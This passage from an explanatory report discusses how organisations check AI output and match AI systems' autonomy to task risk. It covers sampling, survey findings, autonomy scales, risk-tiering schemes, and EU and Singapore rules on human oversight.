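At 20 random reviews per batch, this takes 23 batches. In the example, using those 20 reviews for a random sample lowers the loss avoided by about $360 a batch, but it shows what the other rules miss. The sample also needs unusually careful review, because if reviewers catch only two-thirds of the errors in it, a true error rate of 5% will look like 3.3%.

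Longer AI reports need more spot checks, because the same number of checks gives less assurance as a document gets longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. If the document makes 10 claims, a reviewer who checks 5 at random and finds nothing wrong can be 80% sure that it is clean. If it makes 80 claims, the reviewer needs to check 40 to be as sure. Checking only 5 of the 80 would raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 53%.

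### How much people check at work

In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The 66% includes people who did so once, perhaps for something trivial, where the cost-benefit rule would support skipping the check.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed Americans in May 2025 about their use of AI, at work and elsewhere. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, but Kelley and colleagues warn that this may miss errors that are hard to spot. CPA Practice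 Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a survey by Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, in which 35% of US workers rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output.

Fewer studies measure time spent on review. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) recorded how long workers bidding for jobs spent editing cover letters drafted by an AI tool. Of the workers whose earlier letters were below median quality, 68% averaged less than a minute, compared with 51% of the better writers. The weaker writers, who had the most to gain from the tool, may also have been the least able to improve its drafts. But a cover letter is a low-stakes document, and editing time is only a rough measure of checking.

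Software projects' review records are easy to misread. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. Much of that figure reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each.

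People may also be reviewing agent-written code more often. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at accepted pull requests. The share of agent-written ones that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Reviewing AI-written code may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

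None of these sources reports how long workers typically spend checking AI output, or what share of errors they catch in that time. An organisation can measure both for its own work. *Verified, not generated* recommends logging the time spent on each item and the changes made, so that a decline in checking shows up before the work reaches its users.

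## Matching levels of autonomy to task risk

The cost-benefit rule for a single check assumes a fixed workflow. An organisation also has to set the AI system's level of autonomy, which is how much the system may do before a person must act, approve or be told. Engineers have ranked such levels since the 1970s, and in 2026 several groups published schemes for matching the level to the risk.

### Scales of autonomy

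Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978, for people operating undersea vehicles from a distance. Here are its ten levels, in simplified form, for a system that handles a supplier's invoice:

| Level | What the computer does | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A person decides whether to pay, and pays |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists paying, paying part, querying and rejecting |
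| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists paying and querying |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests paying |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | It pays after a click |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto | It pays at 5 p.m. unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then tells a person | It pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person only if asked | It pays and keeps a record |
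| 9 | Acts, and tells a person only if it decides to | It pays and reports what it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Acts without regard to people | It pays |

The biggest change for a reviewer comes between levels 5 and 6, because a distracted reviewer delays the payment at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An invoice system, for example, might collect invoices and match them to orders automatically but leave the choice of action to a person, and a single rating for the whole system would not show this difference.

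In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels of autonomy after the user's role in each. They illustrate all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, searches and reads, and calls on the agent for summaries or code |
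| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks (such as the data analysis) and can take over the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and suggests directions, but cannot edit the agent's work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so developers could build a capable agent to work at any of these levels. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Exceptions include closed test environments and work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

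These levels describe who controls the work, not whether anyone verifies the result. An operator may paste a false summary into the report without checking it, and an observer may check every reference once the report is finished.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy level by running it on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs. But an agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5 even if its developers had designed it to ask before every step, which conflicts with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy and capability are separate.

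### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on what happens as automation takes over more of a task. While the automation worked, people with more of it performed better and had a lighter workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation coped worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

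The same boundary appears in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where showing evidence was safer than showing a verdict. But most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used simplified laboratory tasks, and all predate current AI. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator.

Even where the trade-off exists, more automation can be the better choice. Suppose it saves $2 on each case where it works and adds $500 to the cost of each failure. The automation then saves money overall if fewer than about one case in 250 fails. If each failure added $50,000, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 25,000.

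### What makes a task risky

Five features of a task determine how much harm an error does, and each affects the checkpoint in a different way.

| Feature | Question | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | How much would an error cost? | How much checking is worthwhile |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo it, and at what cost? | Whether review can wait until after the action |
| Who bears the harm | Does it fall on the user or on someone else? | Who reviews, and who can object |
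| Speed | How soon does the harm follow the action? | Whether a later check would come in time |
| Ease of detection | Would anyone notice the error? | What evidence the reviewer needs |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Requiring approval for bank transfers may prevent a mistaken transfer, but it does not make the money easier to recover once sent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) note that reversibility depends heavily on the application. They count an agent's changes to stored program code as reversible, but not its commands to an industrial chemical process.

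The features also interact. A wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet takes seconds to correct if somebody notices it before a colleague uses it in a budget. Like the employee in the earlier payment example, a reviewer has less reason to look for an error if the harm falls on someone else.

### Capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues work at ExxonMobil and designed their scheme for the company's own reviews of AI systems. They rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5:

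- **A1:** it performs a limited task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out any action.
- **A3:** it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its actions, or other measures to limit harm.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step.
- **A5:** it makes decisions on its own within policies that people set in advance.

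The system's capability determines the highest level of autonomy it can be given. Reviewers then look for a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should not deploy the system in its current form.

In both examples, the company kept the system's autonomy (A) one level below the ceiling set by its capability (C). The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but a supervisor approves consequential repairs (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It can complete analyses that people define (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because the wrong equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

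The second example shows a weakness in relying on low autonomy for safety. Zheng and colleagues write that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation at A2, but also that nobody can independently verify the system's outputs against the facts. The engineers' judgement is then the only safeguard, and the experiments on physicians and radiologists give reason to doubt that experts reliably reject wrong advice.

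The scheme also leaves the hardest step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaires.

### Tiers from a checklist

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives explicit rules for assigning agents to risk tiers. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and its "blast radius" (how widely harm could spread). A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring.

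The highest single score sets the tier, apart from adjustments for the agent's level of autonomy. The rules also include the average score, but it never changes the result, because an agent that scores 1 on everything averages 1, and one that averages 1.5 or more must have scored at least one 2.

Placing an agent in the highest tier if it scores 3 on any dimension prevents low scores on other dimensions from offsetting a serious risk, but it may put most agents in that tier. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be there. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent as illustrations, of which four are in the highest tier and three in the middle.

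The middle tier includes both a tool that suggests code as a programmer types and an agent that makes purchases and payments. The payment agent scores 1 for its authority to act, a score the checklist defines as read-only or advisory. Full authority to carry out transactions should score 3, and that change alone would move the agent to the highest tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

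### A formula tested on two tasks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for agents in financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is the impact of an error, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the total for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool counts 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible overall score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the highest-risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest.

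The cap on *T* stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's example agents scores 9.2 with 60 tools that only read internal data.

One example is an agent that writes meeting notes from a recording and emails them to the attendees. Another is an agent that reads three internal databases and one external one to decide a welfare benefits claim, then issues the decision. The impact scores below are rough judgements. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a 10 to direct control of credit decisions without human confirmation, and a benefits decision is comparable.

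| Task | *I* | *A* | *T* | *R* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes, no review | 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.2 | Lowest |
| Benefits decision, no review | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 33.0 | Highest |
| Benefits decision, an official approves each one | 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Lowest |

The formula separates the two tasks well when nobody reviews either. But once an official has to approve each benefits decision, its score falls almost to that of the meeting notes. An agent that needs approval for every action always stays in the lowest tier, because its score cannot exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.

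Narayanan and Nagaraj require much lighter testing for the lowest tier. An official who approved everything without reading it would therefore leave the agent's errors in place while removing other safeguards. The formula also has no term for who bears the harm, how soon it occurs or how easily someone would notice it.

One remedy is to score the task as if nobody reviewed it, then lower the tier only if there is evidence that the review works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly grants a deployment the tier based on human approval only if the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive, regardless of what its settings require. Approval rates alone cannot show this, but it could be tested by checking whether reviewers catch planted errors.

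*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also argues that a highly autonomous system with a tested way of stopping safely may be safer than one that falls back on an unreliable person.

None of the three schemes has been shown to reduce errors, so for now they are useful mainly as lists of questions to ask. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation to future work, Liu and colleagues score hypothetical agents, and Narayanan and Nagaraj test their system in a simulation of 17 agents. A direct test would have some teams use a scheme and others work without it, then compare how many errors reach the people affected and how much time review takes.

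### Placing three tasks

The table below places three tasks on Feng and colleagues' scale. The placements are judgements based on the five features of risk and the evidence on reviewers, not the results of a trial.

| Task | Level | Checkpoint | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of a routine internal meeting | 4, approver | Approval before notes go to anyone who was not there | The recording, linked to each decision in the notes |
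| A change to a company's software | 3, consultant | Questions about requirements during the work, and approval before the change goes live | A list of changes, and tests with expected results taken from the requirements |
| A decision on a benefits claim | 1, operator | An official decides each claim and gives reasons | The claimant's documents and the relevant rules, without a recommendation |

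Errors in meeting notes usually do little harm, and the people who attended can spot and correct them, so an agent can send them the notes without approval. If the organisation checked a sample against recordings and found few important errors, it could also let the agent send notes to absent colleagues. The agent should have less autonomy with notes of a disciplinary hearing, because they may become evidence against someone. A person should write that record and use the agent's draft only to look for omissions.

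For a code change, the agent can work freely in a separate copy of the program, where its changes are easy to undo. If it asks about unusual cases, like the back-to-back classes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the person can decide how the program should handle them before any code depends on that decision.

Level 4 would be reasonable for a type of change if existing tests cover the requirements, few defects have reached users and the team has practised restoring the old version. Changes that delete customer data or control payments call for level 2, with a programmer writing the critical parts, because restoring the old code would not bring back lost data or money.

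Wrongly refusing a benefits claim can leave someone unable to pay their rent within weeks. The official who made the decision doesn't bear that harm and may never hear about it. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and one in five of those claimants appeals successfully, appeals will reveal only ten of the errors. The agency therefore also needs other officials to decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the first decision.

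Strong results from such a sample could justify letting the system grant simple claims automatically while officials still decide every possible refusal. The sample should include grants, because a wrong grant costs public money and recovering it can hurt the claimant too. If officials using the system made more errors than officials without it, or the system's errors fell mainly on one group of claimants, the agency should stop using it, since level 1 is already the lowest on the scale.

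### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts many systems for deciding benefits claims in its "high-risk" category, along with systems used in hiring and other sensitive areas. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must match each system's risks, autonomy and context of use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

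A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

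These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other older systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

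Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

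Because of the word "solely", the human's role determines whether the restriction applies. European regulators advise that a token approval does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. How much people rely on an output can therefore determine whether the restriction applies.

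The GDPR may change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their position on amending it and other digital laws, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before deployment and to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends auditing whether human oversight remains effective. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, while Singapore's advice on approval depends more on the particular action.

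### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that its system is fit for use. A rule against "solely" automated decisions also encourages agencies to add a nominal reviewer, much as the formula above gives a lower risk score to any agent whose actions need approval.

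Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

The AI Act requires more than a nominal reviewer, since Article 14 calls for effective oversight and Article 26 for competent people with authority. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Qazi and colleagues' trial with AI-trained physicians also suggests that being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard.

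Another reply is that, besides catching errors, a human decision-maker can hear a claimant's unusual circumstances, explain the decision and answer for it. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person can change the outcome. Otherwise, they may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little power to control.

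The legal scholar Johann Laux argues for better institutions around human overseers, because their competence and motivation should not be taken for granted. This is compatible with Green's proposal, and the evidence on reviewers supports trying both. People catch more errors under some designs, so Green's first objection is too strong if it means that oversight can never work. But results vary so much between designs that an agency cannot assume its own design will work.

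To meet Green's standard, the agency would have to test officials on past claims, some with planted errors, before using the benefits system on real claimants. Public approval would not replace that test, because the people reviewing the agency's case for the system could approve it as uncritically as they might any other document.
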